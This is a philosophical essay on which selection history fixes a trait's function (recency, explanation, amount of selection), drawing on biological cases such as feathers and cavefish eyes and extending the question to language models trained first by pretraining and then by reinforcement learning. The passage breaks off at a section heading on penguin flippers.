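# Which Selection History Fixes a Function? Recency, Explanation and Amount of Selection in Organisms and Trained Models

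## What selected functions are and how they come to conflict

The function of a biological trait is what the trait is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, and, if the leading hypothesis is right, a zebra's stripes are for keeping biting flies off. Nobody designed hearts or stripes, so philosophers of biology have long asked what makes such statements true. One of the most influential answers is the selected-effects theory, which Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others developed from the 1980s on. On this theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier traits of the same kind. Philosophers also call this a proper function, or an etiological function because it depends on causal history.

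Selection has often favoured the same trait for different effects at different times, so the theory needs a rule for which period of selection determines the trait's function. A similar problem arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, if their training is a kind of selection. Developers first train these models to predict text, then to give answers that score well with people or automatic checks, and these two aims can diverge.

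### The heart's pumping and the heart's noise

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise can be useful, since a doctor can listen to it, but nobody thinks it is the heart's function. The selected-effects theory explains the difference by past selection. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped well survived and bred more than those whose hearts pumped badly, while the noise helped neither group. A nose holding up a pair of glasses is the stock example of a useful accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists three things that philosophers commonly want from a theory of function: a distinction between function and accident, an account of how a function can explain why a trait exists, and room for malfunction.

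Pumping can explain why there are hearts today, even though an effect comes after its cause, because the pumping that explains them was done by hearts in earlier generations. Those hearts' owners left more offspring because of the pumping, and the offspring inherited what it takes to grow a heart. The philosopher Justin Garson adds that this explains a fact about a population, and only in part. Selection helps to explain why stripes are common among zebras, but to explain why one particular zebra has them, Garson would look to that animal's genes and development.

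The selected-effects account can explain malfunction. A heart's selection history determines its function, and its present condition determines whether it can perform that function, so a heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping. On Robert Cummins's rival account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, so a heart that cannot move enough blood because of a hole in its wall lacks the function rather than failing to perform it. Cummins accepts this result, but selected-effects theorists consider it a good reason to bring in history, because medicine is largely about parts that fail to do what they are supposed to do. "Supposed to" is not a moral term here and means only that failure is possible.

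One objection to the theory is that William Harvey wrote about the heart's function in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published, so he can hardly have meant anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that the theory is a theoretical definition, like "water is H2O", and does not report what people have in mind when they use the word "function". People could talk about water long before they knew its chemistry. Neander preferred to analyse the concept of function, but as today's biologists use it rather than as Harvey did.

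### Several functions, and functions at odds

A trait can have several selection histories, each a stretch of selection for one effect, and each can give it a function. These functions usually don't conflict. A tongue tastes food and pushes it towards the throat in the same mouthful. A duck's foot may paddle and walk a little worse than a foot specialised for either task, but this compromise in structure isn't a conflict of functions, because the duck paddles on water and walks on land. Functions conflict when two selection histories give one trait functions that require different behaviour in the same situation, so that succeeding by one history's standard means failing by the other's.

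The brain's reward system may be a real case of such conflict. On Garson's account, evolution gave it the function of pursuing things like food and sex, while learning within a single life can give it the function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both. When food and cocaine are both available, it cannot perform both functions. Garson also borrows an example from the biologist D. S. Wilson, sexual aggression in water striders, which selection among individuals may favour and selection among groups may oppose. This example fits less neatly, because selection against a behaviour does not give that behaviour a function. It yields two functions only if the trait is taken to be whatever governs mating, with individual selection favouring persistence and group selection favouring restraint.

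Harriet Fagerberg counted such conflicts against Garson's version of the theory, in which learning as well as evolution can confer functions. Garson replies that the older version has them too, because natural selection works at several levels at once, and that they are not a flaw in a theory. People can hold contradictory beliefs, and nobody rejects a theory of belief for allowing it. This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the drug-seeking reward system is malfunctioning. The system works well by one standard and badly by the other, so anyone who wants a simple answer has to put one function above the other.

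Three rules for identifying functions from selection history matter here. The modern-history rule, from Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths, is that a trait's function is what selection has favoured it for in the recent past. The explanatory rule, drawn from Neander's work, is that the function is the effect whose selection explains why the trait is there, whenever that selection happened. The weighting rule ranks functions by the amount of selection for each or, in a trained model, the amount of optimization.

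### Two stages of training

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how developers set the weights in two main phases.

The first is pretraining. Developers feed the model the beginning of some existing text, compare its probabilities with the actual next token, and change the weights by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, after training on the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the model should give "way" a higher probability after "unhappy in its own". The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error is zero if *p*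 is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Developers call the result a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use in conversation.

Post-training covers everything after that. Developers may train the model to imitate example answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human ratings, another model's ratings, or a check such as whether a sum is correct. The objective is then a high score, even if other text would have been more likely. Post-training alters the weights that pretraining produced, so the same mechanism in a model can have a history in both stages.

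The two objectives mostly agree, since true and helpful sentences are also common in text. But suppose someone has filled in a quiz sheet with New York as the capital of the United States and Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil, and the text breaks off after "The capital of Australia is". That person would probably have written "Sydney" next, so "Sydney" is a good continuation by the pretraining objective. If the raters in post-training rewarded truth, the answer should be "Canberra". Without the earlier mistakes, the two objectives might not conflict here.

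The example adapts one in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), which is about whether a model's internal states represent real cities and countries or only patterns among words. The paper's argument depends on the difference between function and accident. A base model often produces true sentences, but their truth is a fortunate side effect, because pretraining favoured them for being probable. When raters mark down falsehoods, falsity itself causes the change in the model, so producing truths can become part of the model's function. Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the internal states of two pretrained models to misplace cities on the map, and found that the models then did worse at naming the country a city is in. By the paper's reasoning, they should have measured success by the probability of an answer rather than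 its truth, because neither model had been trained on human ratings.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

All this assumes that training can confer functions as natural selection does. The traditional theory gives reason to doubt this, because it limits functions to things that reproduce or are copied, and a model's weights do not have offspring.

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) argues for dropping the restriction to reproduction. It says a trait's function is whatever it did that led it either to reproduce more than the alternatives in its population or to be retained when they were not. Garson calls the second route differential retention. It lets a thing gain a function by doing something that made it outlast the alternatives, even if it was never copied. Garson argues that people accept the selected-effects theory because it separates function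 from accident, explains why traits are there and allows for malfunction. Differential retention does all of this too, so a theorist who accepts reproduction but excludes retention needs to justify the exclusion.

The main example comes from experiments in the 1960s, in which Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one eye of newborn kittens. Over the following months, most neurons in the kittens' visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and they stayed that way after the closed eye could see again. Disuse alone cannot explain this, since kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that responded to both. Wiesel and Hubel inferred that the connections, or synapses, from the open eye had displaced those from the closed one. Garson argues that the surviving synapses acquired the new function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because they survived by carrying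 it. If two neurons strengthen their connection merely because they are often active together, and not at the expense of a rival connection, Garson holds that there is no selection and so no new function.

A theory this liberal seems to apply even to rocks. Waves wear down the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, but no one thinks a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson answered that the rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes does not affect the others. Neander then suggested a counterexample, a heap of rocks that grind against each other, and Garson added that each member of a population must affect many others, not just its neighbours.

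Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, found this unconvincing. Rocks small enough for the waves to lift and mix will knock against many others, and it would be odd if they had functions while bigger rocks in a heap had none. Biologists also disagree about whether the members of a population must interact. Richard Lewontin, for example, held that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates in more broth than they can use. Bourrat prefers to say that a rock's hardness does have the function of resisting erosion, but to a very slight degree compared with a heart's function of pumping.

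In a 2024 revision, Garson conceded that this notion of population had not been justified and offered a justification. If a population were whatever lies inside a boundary, such as the wolves of Idaho, functions would depend on where an investigator drew the boundary, whereas interactions exist regardless of what anyone thinks. Garson also tightened the condition, building on a proposal by Peter Schulte about competition. The members of a population must now be of the same type and draw on a common resource, so that one member's use of it helps or hinders the others' use and thereby affects their prospects. Rocks draw on no such resource, so they gain no functions. But Lewontin's bacteria, which have more broth than they need, seem to gain none either, though many biologists would say that they undergo selection.

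Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model is close enough to selection for the purposes of theories that base meaning on function. Arrangements of weights that reduce error tend to persist, as traits that raise fitness do, and what an arrangement did to reduce error can count as its function. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower error by design, but they think this difference does not matter because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That may well be so, but it does not settle whether training meets the population condition. An ordinary training run keeps adjusting one set of weights, with no competing sets to select among.

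Some of the mathematics of evolution carries over to this case. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Russell Lande's equation for the evolution of an average trait, Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄, is a formula for climbing a gradient. The average moves in the direction that raises mean fitness W̄, by an amount that depends on the variation G. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives one general form for both natural selection and gradient descent, Δθ = **Mf** + **b** + ξ. Here θ stands for the traits or weights, **f** for the slope of performance, **M** for a rescaling of the step, **b** for influences such as momentum, and ξ for noise. In a population, **M** represents how the traits vary and **f** how fitness depends on them. As the population clusters more tightly around its average, the formula becomes a rule for updating a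 single set of values, so the equations can keep the same form without a population. But it is hard to derive functions from these equations. Frank calls the law a way of partitioning change and not an empirical hypothesis, and it also covers Newton's method for finding the lowest point of a curve, which surely gives no function to the number it finds.

The mechanisms inside the network are a more promising candidate for the population. They form during training and share a fixed stock of weights, and if one mechanism's use of weights leaves fewer for another, they resemble the kitten's synapses. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a possible example, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on a form of addition. The network first memorized examples, later developed a general method, and then lost the parts that had done the memorizing. Garson's condition would require that the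 general method drove those parts out, and whether it did is a further question. Reinforcement learning is an easier case. The model tries various answers, and the successful ones become more likely and the rest less likely, much as an animal learns by trial and error to pull a lever for food, which Garson already accepts as a source of functions. Pretraining involves no such trial and error, so a strict reader of Garson might accept that reinforcement learning produces functions but deny that pretraining does. On that reading, a model could not have a conflict between functions from pretraining and functions from reinforcement learning. These are extensions of Garson's view to language models, not Garson's own claims.

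Some philosophers would not base a model's functions on its training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that models are artifacts and get their functions from the people who design, deploy and use them. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it only ever learned to predict text, and its parts have the function of doing whatever helps it answer, whether or not anyone knows what that is. Roman builders didn't know which minerals made their concrete last in seawater, but on this account the minerals still had a function. The account suits engineers who want to know whether a model does its present job. It also makes the quiz sheet case easy, since the answer depends on what the model is being used for. But it doesn't explain how the model came to have its mechanisms, which was a main reason for appealing to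 selection.

The premise that training confers selected functions is therefore open to dispute, and all later claims here about the selected functions of language models depend on it. Published work that accepts the premise is mostly about what a model's internal states represent. Using the three rules to rank a model's functions means extending them from biology, where the cases do not depend on the premise.

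## Feathers and cavefish eyes as tests of the recent-selection rule

Feathers probably did not first evolve for flight. The most primitive ones known come from animals that could not fly, and one long-standing theory is that feathers spread because they kept animals warm. Other biologists favour display, and a few have argued for flight. If the warmth theory is right, a rule that takes a trait's function from the selection that first established it has the strange implication that a swift's wing feathers are for insulation and that flying is a fortunate side effect, like the sound of a heartbeat.

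Many other traits raise the same difficulty. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, repeats several examples from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. The organs some eels use to stun prey may once have only sensed it, and the chemicals that carry signals in the brain may have started as signals between individuals. A rule based on original selection would often give the wrong function, and because nobody is certain about these histories, it would seldom let anyone be sure of the right one.

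In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) object in similar terms to giving the first of many selection pressures a special status. They argue that an explanation of why there are so many feathers in the world must include flight as much as warmth, because a trait's persistence needs explaining as well as its origin. This is a good reason to count later selection, but not to ignore earlier selection, since by the same argument warmth is still part of the explanation.

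### Godfrey-Smith's five clauses

Godfrey-Smith set out his version of the modern-history rule in 1994. Most of the recent selection that counts under it is maintaining selection, which preserves an existing trait by removing worse variants. A pigeon with badly formed wing feathers will probably leave fewer young than its neighbours, so good feathers stay common even though they stopped spreading long ago.

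The full definition, which Schwartz quotes, has five clauses. The function of a thing *m* is to do *F* if and only if:

- (i) *m* belongs to a family *T*, a line of things copied from one another;
- (ii) members of *T* are parts of real biological systems of some type *S*;
- (iii) the copying passes on a property, or a cluster of properties, *C*;
- (iv) things like *m* exist now partly because earlier members of *T* did well under recent selection, by adding to the fitness of the *S* systems;
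- (v) selection favoured members of *T* because they did *F*, and they did it by having *C*.

For a pigeon, *m* might be a single flight feather, *T* the line of flight feathers that led to it, and *S* the pigeons that grew them. *C* would include the stiff shaft and the microscopic hooks that hold the feather in the shape of an airfoil, and *F* would be helping the bird fly.

The requirement of a copied family deals with an old counterexample to the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 proposal that a thing's function is, roughly, whatever it does that explains why it is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes a small rock in a fast stream that stays put only because it holds up a larger one. On Wright's analysis, holding up the larger rock is the small rock's function. But the small rock is not a copy of earlier rocks, so it fails clause (i). Godfrey-Smith admits that the requirement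 has a drawback, because states that a brain acquires by learning also have no obvious line of copies behind them. Garson's later theory of differential retention would restore functions to some of these states.

Clauses (ii) and (iv) together require the trait to have helped some larger system. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, explains why, using a fruit fly gene called segregation distorter. A male with one copy of a gene normally passes it on in half of his sperm. This gene disables sperm that carry the other version, so it is present in 95 to 99 per cent of the sperm that work. Males with two copies are sterile or die young. The gene persists because it disrupts sperm production, but Godfrey-Smith thought that biologists reserve the word "function" for parts that are helpful, so the definition excludes this effect. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper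 Functions*, says that the effect of a similar gene in mice does have a function, but for the gene and not for the mouse.

The five clauses do not require *m* itself to do *F*, so *m* can malfunction. A feather whose hooks never lock is still for flying if selection favoured recent feathers of its family for that.

Because clause (v) includes no date, selection for warmth in a distant ancestor could supply the function while recent selection for something else satisfied clause (iv). To rule this out, clause (v) must refer to the same recent selection as clause (iv). An old function then lapses when selection stops favouring it, but a trait can still have several current functions. Terrill and Shultz (2023) point out that any given feather performs many functions over its lifetime, and that these may help or hinder one another under selection. If recent selection has favoured a pigeon's body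 feathers both for holding in heat and for giving the bird a smooth outline, the modern-history rule assigns them both functions but provides no way to rank the two.

### Function and evolutionary history

Godfrey-Smith had another reason for the time limit. In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about why an animal behaves as it does: what mechanism produces the behaviour, how the behaviour develops, what its current function is, and how it evolved. Students of animal behaviour have treated this division almost as dogma. But if a function simply is a history of selection, function and evolutionary history no longer look like separate subjects.

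Some philosophers concluded that functions must concern the future. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter held that a trait's functions come from its present propensity to succeed under selection, whatever happened in the past. Godfrey-Smith preferred to keep basing functions on past selection, but only on recent selection. On his view, an evolutionary explanation is about how a trait became established, and a functional explanation is about what has maintained it recently. The evolutionary explanation of feathers might then involve warmth or chance, while the functional explanation involves flight.

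Schwartz does not find this distinction very impressive but suspects that biology needs nothing stronger. Popa (2011), in *Etiological Theories of Functions and Functional Explanations in Biology*, argues that neither the modern-history theory nor the wider etiological account can support the distinction by itself. Popa is partly right, because recent selection is still evolutionary history. Consider a finch that hatches in a cage too small to fly in. Its wing feathers do nothing for its survival, so they have no current value, but under the modern-history rule their function is still flight. That is the right result, since a theory of function has to allow for traits that cannot do their jobs. But it means Godfrey-Smith's functional explanations coincide with claims about current value only where conditions have not changed much.

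### Eyes that no longer see

Griffiths's case for a time limit comes from traits that have lost their functions. Animals from most major groups have moved into permanently dark caves and tended to lose their eyes and colour. One of the best-studied is a small Mexican fish, *Astyanax mexicanus*. According to Jeffery's *Regressive evolution in Astyanax cavefish*, this species includes a surface form and many cave forms, some of which underwent these changes independently.

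Biologists call the shrunken eyes of cavefish vestiges, traits that selection no longer favours for what they once did. The human appendix is usually considered another example. Selection favoured the eyes of the cavefish's ancestors for seeing, so if any past selection were enough to fix a function, the shrunken eyes would still be for seeing, and every fish in the cave would have a malfunctioning pair. Griffiths therefore wanted a definition that allows a trait to lose a function altogether, as well as to fail to perform one.

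Griffiths shows that a trait can be a vestige without having withered. Some primates bared their teeth to prepare for attack. In humans, on Darwin's account, the expression now only communicates anger, so it is a vestige in relation to attack even though it is intact. A useless trait can also survive intact because no variants arise for selection to work on. Defining a vestige as any trait that has stopped performing its function would wrongly include malfunctioning traits. And a fish's eyes should not lose their function during a short change in the environment, such as a few years of muddy water, and then regain it afterwards.

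Griffiths defines a vestige relative to a function and a length of time. A trait is a vestige with respect to *F* if it has not contributed to fitness by doing *F* for an "evolutionarily significant" period, and a vestige outright if this is true of all its past functions. A trait can therefore be a vestige in one population but not in another, which fits *Astyanax*, a species with sighted surface fish and blind cavefish.

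The idea also works for things people make. Some ornaments on classical stone buildings imitate the joinery of older wooden buildings, and Maori carvers make pendants shaped like fish-hooks. Griffiths counts these shapes as vestiges because people stopped choosing them for their original use so long ago that they would have disappeared if they had not become decorative. The argument requires alternatives and something that selects among them, but not genes, so it might extend to a trained network that loses abilities its training no longer exercises.

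A trait can have a function under Griffiths's definition without spreading or even being common. Neander had required the function to be an effect that made the underlying genotype increase. Griffiths objects with a standard model of animal conflict, in which "Doves" back down from serious fights and "Hawks" do not. Hawks do well when they are rare, but as they become common they meet and injure one another more often, and the two types can settle into a stable mixture. If Hawks invade a population of Doves, selection soon maintains the Doves because they avoid injury, even though their numbers have only fallen. Griffiths therefore defines a function as an effect that a selective explanation must mention to account for the trait's current "non-zero proportion" in the population. Garson gives the real example of the ruff, a wading bird in which about one male in a hundred looks like a female.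 The features of this disguise have functions although selection keeps the disguise rare.

### How long is recent?

Godfrey-Smith does not say how recent selection has to be, but Griffiths defines the period by how long a useless trait would take to degenerate. A period is evolutionarily significant when, given the mutation rate and population size, biologists would expect enough variants to have appeared for the trait to regress noticeably if it contributed nothing to fitness.

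A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose that one gene controls the eye. Each fish has two copies of it, so a population of *N* fish has 2*N* copies. If each copy has a chance *u* per generation of mutating into a version that makes a worse eye, then on average 2*Nu* new variants appear in each generation, and *k* variants take

*t* = *k* / 2*Nu* generations.

Let *u* be 0.00001, and suppose that 100 variants are enough for the eye to regress. With 10,000 fish, 0.2 new variants appear per generation, so 100 take 500 generations to appear. With 1,000 fish, the rate is 0.02, so 100 take 5,000 generations.

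Suppose that two such populations entered dark caves 2,000 generations ago. On Griffiths's approach, the eye is already a vestige in the larger population but is still for seeing in the smaller one, because the smaller population has not yet had a fair chance to lose its eyes. This sounds odd, since the eye has been equally useless for the same length of time in both.

Among other things, the calculation leaves out what happens to the variants after they appear. Most new variants die out by chance within a few generations. If a damaged eye makes no difference to fitness, the chance that a given variant will eventually replace all the others is 1/(2*N*). Successful variants then arise at a rate of 2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*, or one every 100,000 generations, whatever the population size. If growing an eye lowers fitness, so that each copy of the damaged version brings a small advantage *s*, the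 chance of success in a reasonably large population is about 2*s*, and successful variants arise at a rate of 4*Nus*. With an advantage of 1 per cent, one arises every 250 generations in the larger population and every 2,500 in the smaller.

So the length of the period and whether population size affects it depend partly on why useless eyes degenerate. Griffiths assumes they degenerate because producing them uses resources. But according to *Adaptive evolution of eye degeneration in the Mexican blind cavefish*, a review of work on *Astyanax*, biologists had not settled whether selection or the build-up of neutral mutations was responsible.

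The calculation also ignores the many genes that help build an eye, their different effect sizes, the variants that the first fish brought into the cave, and later breeding with surface fish. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, because Griffiths's definition requires only "sufficient" variants for "significant" regression. Griffiths has explained what recency should depend on, which Godfrey-Smith did not attempt, but a biologist could rarely use the explanation to date the loss of a function.

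### Useful traits that selection may not be maintaining

Schwartz accepts what Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths say about feathers and vestiges, but argues that their recent-selection rule takes functions away from traits that plainly have them. A trait can be useful without being under selection for its usefulness, because selection on a trait requires heritable variation that affects fitness. If everyone in a population has the same sort of heart, their hearts keep them alive, but there is no selection for that sort of heart.

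Selection can itself cause this situation. If a trait is vital, parents whose offspring reliably develop it will have more surviving descendants than parents whose offspring sometimes don't. Selection can therefore favour patterns of development that produce the normal trait despite mutations, a process biologists call canalisation. Schwartz cites computer models by Andreas Wagner in which this happens, and a fruit fly experiment by Stephen Stearns and Tadeusz Kawecki. Stearns and Kawecki estimated how much each of several traits mattered to fitness, then disturbed the flies' genes by inserting pieces of DNA at random. The traits that mattered most to fitness varied least. If this is typical, the traits that most clearly have functions have the least variation for maintaining selection to act on.

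Schwartz concedes that nobody knows how often canalisation removes heritable variation completely. A feather depends on many genes and mutations are common, so some birds have surely hatched with inferior feathers in recent times. But selection may have eliminated them for reasons unrelated to flight. Suppose a mutation produces feathers that are worse both for flying and for holding heat, and the chicks that have them die of hypothermia before they try to fly. Selection has then maintained normal feathers because they are warm, not because they are better for flying. The same could happen if the mutation made chicks worse at getting their parents to feed them, or if it fatally damaged some other tissue.

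Research on the mouse gene *Syk* suggests that such cases are plausible. Two groups of researchers bred mice without the gene to study its apparently crucial role in the development of B cells, a type of immune cell. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not formed properly. Schwartz infers that selection may maintain *Syk* for its role in the embryo rather than in the immune system.

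This is possible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the researchers removed the gene entirely, and natural mutations are often milder. A version of *Syk* that produced normal blood vessels but slightly worse B cells would let the mouse survive long enough for its immune system to matter. The feather story has a similar weakness. Clause (iv) requires only that recent selection be part of the reason why feathers exist, so it is met if selection removed even one kind of recent variant for impairing flight. Flight would fail to be a function only if practically every recent variant that impaired flight was eliminated for some other reason, which is hard to believe of something with as many parts as a feather.

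A lack of recent selection is easier to believe of simpler traits, or of those that seldom vary. Buller notes that field studies had found selection on many features of animals' form, very few of their physiology, and almost none of their biochemistry. He thinks the most likely reason is that physiology and biochemistry vary less, though it may also be that beaks are easier to measure than enzymes. If Buller is right, the modern-history rule is least secure for the chemical processes that every cell depends on.

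Schwartz also objects that few studies have shown directly that a trait in a wild population is heritable, varies and affects fitness. Schwartz concludes that if an organ counts as a heart partly because of its function, and its function depends on recent selection, biologists could almost never be confident that something is a heart, although in fact they are confident. Biologists can be much surer about selection in the distant past, when a trait was taking shape. For example, it is hard to see how a feather's hooks and barbs could have come to fit together so well if selection had never favoured flight.

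Cave animals give biologists some indirect evidence about recent selection. Eyes tend to degenerate when they stop being useful, so if a complex organ has stayed in good order for a very long time, something has probably been maintaining it. But this doesn't show which of the organ's effects has been responsible, and strong canalisation could produce the same stability.

How much the lack of evidence matters depends on what a theory of function is supposed to do. If it is a theoretical definition, as Millikan holds, a function could be real even if nobody could confirm it. Godfrey-Smith's stated aim was an analysis guided by the role that the concept of function plays in science. For that purpose, it is awkward if scientists who regularly use the concept lack the evidence it calls for. Schwartz reports that Millikan and David Magnus both suggested a reply, which is that biologists simply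 assume that useful traits are under maintaining selection. Schwartz answers that biologists often discuss the possibility that they are not, for example in disputes about why some birds help to raise chicks that are not their own, and still talk about functions in those discussions.

### Accepting the risk

Godfrey-Smith anticipated this problem in 1994. He acknowledged that many traits may survive through "various kinds of inertia" and not because of anything they have been doing. If so, many statements about functions are false. But if functions are to explain why traits exist, he wrote, "there is no avoiding risks of this sort".

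This answer is logically fair. Anyone who says that traits have functions because selection explains them must accept that, without selection, there are no functions. But the risk that a trait turns out to have no function depends on how recent the selection must be. A trait as intricate as a feather has almost certainly been under selection for flight at some time. It is much less certain that it has been under such selection recently, and Schwartz complains that Godfrey-Smith treats these two cases as equally risky. Human traits are especially at risk because our ancestors lived for long periods in small populations, where chance has more influence and selection less. Recent selection may therefore have done little to maintain some traits that doctors regard as functional.

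Shanahan (2011), in *Phylogenetic Inertia and Darwin's Higher Law*, argues that evolutionary inertia, from a Darwinian point of view, is an expected effect of selection and not an alternative to it. On this view, selection may still explain a trait that persists by inertia, but the selection happened long ago. This helps anyone who would count selection whenever it happened, but not Godfrey-Smith, whose definition excludes old selection.

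### Selection that would have happened

Griffiths has a more substantial answer to the cases without variation. Griffiths's definition of function covers selection that acted during the last evolutionarily significant period, and also selection that would have acted "had the mutation rate not fallen below expectation". Griffiths credits Neander with seeing the need for this second part. Suppose that, by luck, no bird of some species hatched with inferior flight feathers during that whole period. The feathers are still for flying, because selection would have removed inferior ones if they had appeared at the usual rate.

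This covers luck but not canalisation, where mutations occur at the usual rate but don't change the trait. Griffiths's definition of the period helps more with canalisation, because it depends on how many variants of the trait biologists would expect, and canalisation makes variants rarer. In the earlier calculation, if nine mutations in ten stopped affecting the eye, *u* would fall to 0.000001, and the period for 10,000 fish would grow from 500 generations to 5,000. As *u* approaches zero, the period grows without limit and eventually reaches back to a time when the trait varied and selection favoured it, so even a completely canalised heart would be for pumping.

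This lets the heart keep its function, but "recent" then means almost nothing. If the period can cover hundreds of millions of years, the rule becomes very like the theory without a time limit that Griffiths set out to correct. The problem of vestiges also returns, since a canalised trait that became useless would take an enormous time to lose its function. The less a trait can vary, the less past selection the time limit excludes, and a language model whose weights no longer change would be an extreme case.

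Counting selection that never took place is also a problem, because a selected function is supposed to help explain why a trait exists, and hypothetical selection can't do that. In the lucky species, today's birds have good feathers because they inherited them and no mutants appeared. Selection would have acted against any mutants, but that explains only why the feathers would probably have survived if mutants had appeared.

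None of this helps with the hypothermia case, where mutations occur at the normal rate and selection removes them, but because they leave birds cold. An explanation of why normal feathers persist therefore need not mention flight. This result is awkward to describe in Griffiths's own terms, in which being a vestige depends on whether a trait has recently contributed to fitness by doing *F*, while having the function depends on whether selection has favoured the trait, or would have, for doing *F*. The surviving birds use their feathers to fly, and flying keeps them alive, so the feathers are not vestiges in relation to flight, but flight is not their function either.

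### Continuing usefulness

Schwartz's alternative is to separate the requirement of selection from the requirement of recency. On the continuing-usefulness account, a type of trait has the proper function *F* at a given time if and only if it meets two conditions:

- at some earlier time, selection established, modified or maintained the trait because doing *F* added to its bearers' fitness;
- doing *F* has recently made an important contribution to the survival and reproduction of organisms with the trait.

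A function requires past selection, however ancient, and recent usefulness. Feathers are for flying even if they first evolved for warmth, because selection must have favoured flight at some stage and flying still keeps birds alive. This holds even if feathers have not varied lately, or if chicks with inferior ones die of cold. The eyes of naked mole rats, Schwartz's example of a vestige, were selected for in the past but have not been useful recently. This account also preserves Tinbergen's distinction, since functional explanations concern only products of selection that are still useful in the way that selection favoured.

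Some philosophers doubted whether it makes sense to say that a trait contributes to fitness when nothing is selecting it, because fitness is usually a comparison and here there is nothing to compare the trait with. Schwartz replies that a biologist can work out how flying helps a bird feed and escape predators the way one works out what a part does in a machine. This is Cummins's notion of function, which Godfrey-Smith and Millikan accept but distinguish from their own.

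An argument from Buller strengthens this reply. A polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy. Since every bear with a warm coat also has a heavy one, comparing how well bears survive cannot show whether selection favoured warmth or weight. To say that it favoured warmth, a biologist has to know that warmth, rather than weight, helped the bears survive. Defenders of the modern-history rule therefore need the idea of a causal contribution to fitness as much as Schwartz does, and can hardly object to it.

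If feathers have not varied for a million years, their usefulness in that time helps to explain why there are still birds with feathers at all, since birds that depend on flight would have died out without useful feathers. It does not explain why birds have these feathers and not others. For that, Schwartz relies on earlier selection, which can explain the form of the feather. Together, recent usefulness and earlier selection seem to me to explain about as much as maintaining selection does, though as two explanations instead of one.

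Schwartz's account doesn't define "recently" or "importantly", though Griffiths's period could supply a definition of "recently". Schwartz also admits that the account depends on how biologists divide an animal into traits. If they describe a new effect as the result of a change to an old structure, the old structure gains a function. If they describe the same change as the addition of a new structure, only the new structure gains a function.

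Buller would go further and drop selection from the definition. On Buller's "weak theory", a trait has the function *F* if the trait is hereditary and doing *F* contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors. The advantage of this theory is that it covers traits that have never varied. Suppose some process is essential for making eggs and sperm, and no mutation has ever produced an alternative. There has never been selection for that process, so it has no function on Schwartz's account or on the modern-history rule, but it has one on Buller's.

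An example that Godfrey-Smith takes from the biologist Richard Levins counts against such a liberal theory. Fruit flies develop faster in the heat and end up smaller, apparently as an unavoidable result of their metabolism. Large flies lose moisture more slowly, so being large is an advantage in dry air. Where one Middle Eastern population lives, the hot places are humid and the cooler ones dry, so the flies grow large where it helps them. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, and the same metabolism makes the flies small where they would do better to be large. Godfrey-Smith denies that the metabolism of the Middle Eastern flies has the function of fitting their size to the humidity, because the match is accidental. The weak theory seems to give it that function, since the effect is hereditary and useful. Schwartz's account does not, because selection never favoured the metabolism for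 that effect. His account therefore keeps the distinction between function and accident, but it also denies functions to useful traits that have never varied.

Schwartz's objection has not displaced the modern-history rule. In 2024, Garson still summarised the traditional theory as the view that a trait's function is what it was recently selected for. The continuing-usefulness account also helps less than the modern-history rule in choosing between histories. On that account, if feathers once evolved for warmth and still keep a bird warm, they have that function as well as flight, however long ago selection last favoured them for warmth. If warmth and flight ever required different feathers, the account would give no reason to put flight first because it is newer.

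## The penguin's flipper and the selection that explains a trait

Karen Neander's definition of function doesn't specify when the selection must have happened. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) defined "the/a proper function" of a part as something earlier parts of the same type did that added to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce the part. Inclusive fitness measures how well organisms pass on their genes through relatives as well as through their own young.

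The ancestors could have lived at any time. If feathers first spread because they were warm, warmth qualifies as a function of feathers however long ago that was. Buller summarises the standard theory as requiring only that there was selection for the effect "at some point in evolutionary history". The "the/a" in the definition allows a part to have one function or several, but the definition does not rank them.

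Neander based functions on selection because she thought statements of function explain things. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, quote two examples from another paper she published in 1991. A koala's pouch protects its young, which "does seem to explain why koalas have pouches", and a bee's dance directs other bees to pollen, which seems to explain why bees dance. Neander held that statements of function always support such explanations, because selection for the effect is part of how the trait came to be there.

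The explanatory rule uses this idea to choose between selection histories. The history that explains the trait supplies its function, however old that history is. Neander did not propose the idea for this purpose. The rule is easy to apply to the koala's pouch, since selection has presumably favoured it for the same thing throughout. The penguin's flipper is harder, because selection favoured the limb first for flying and then for swimming.

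### Four ways to ask why penguins have flippers

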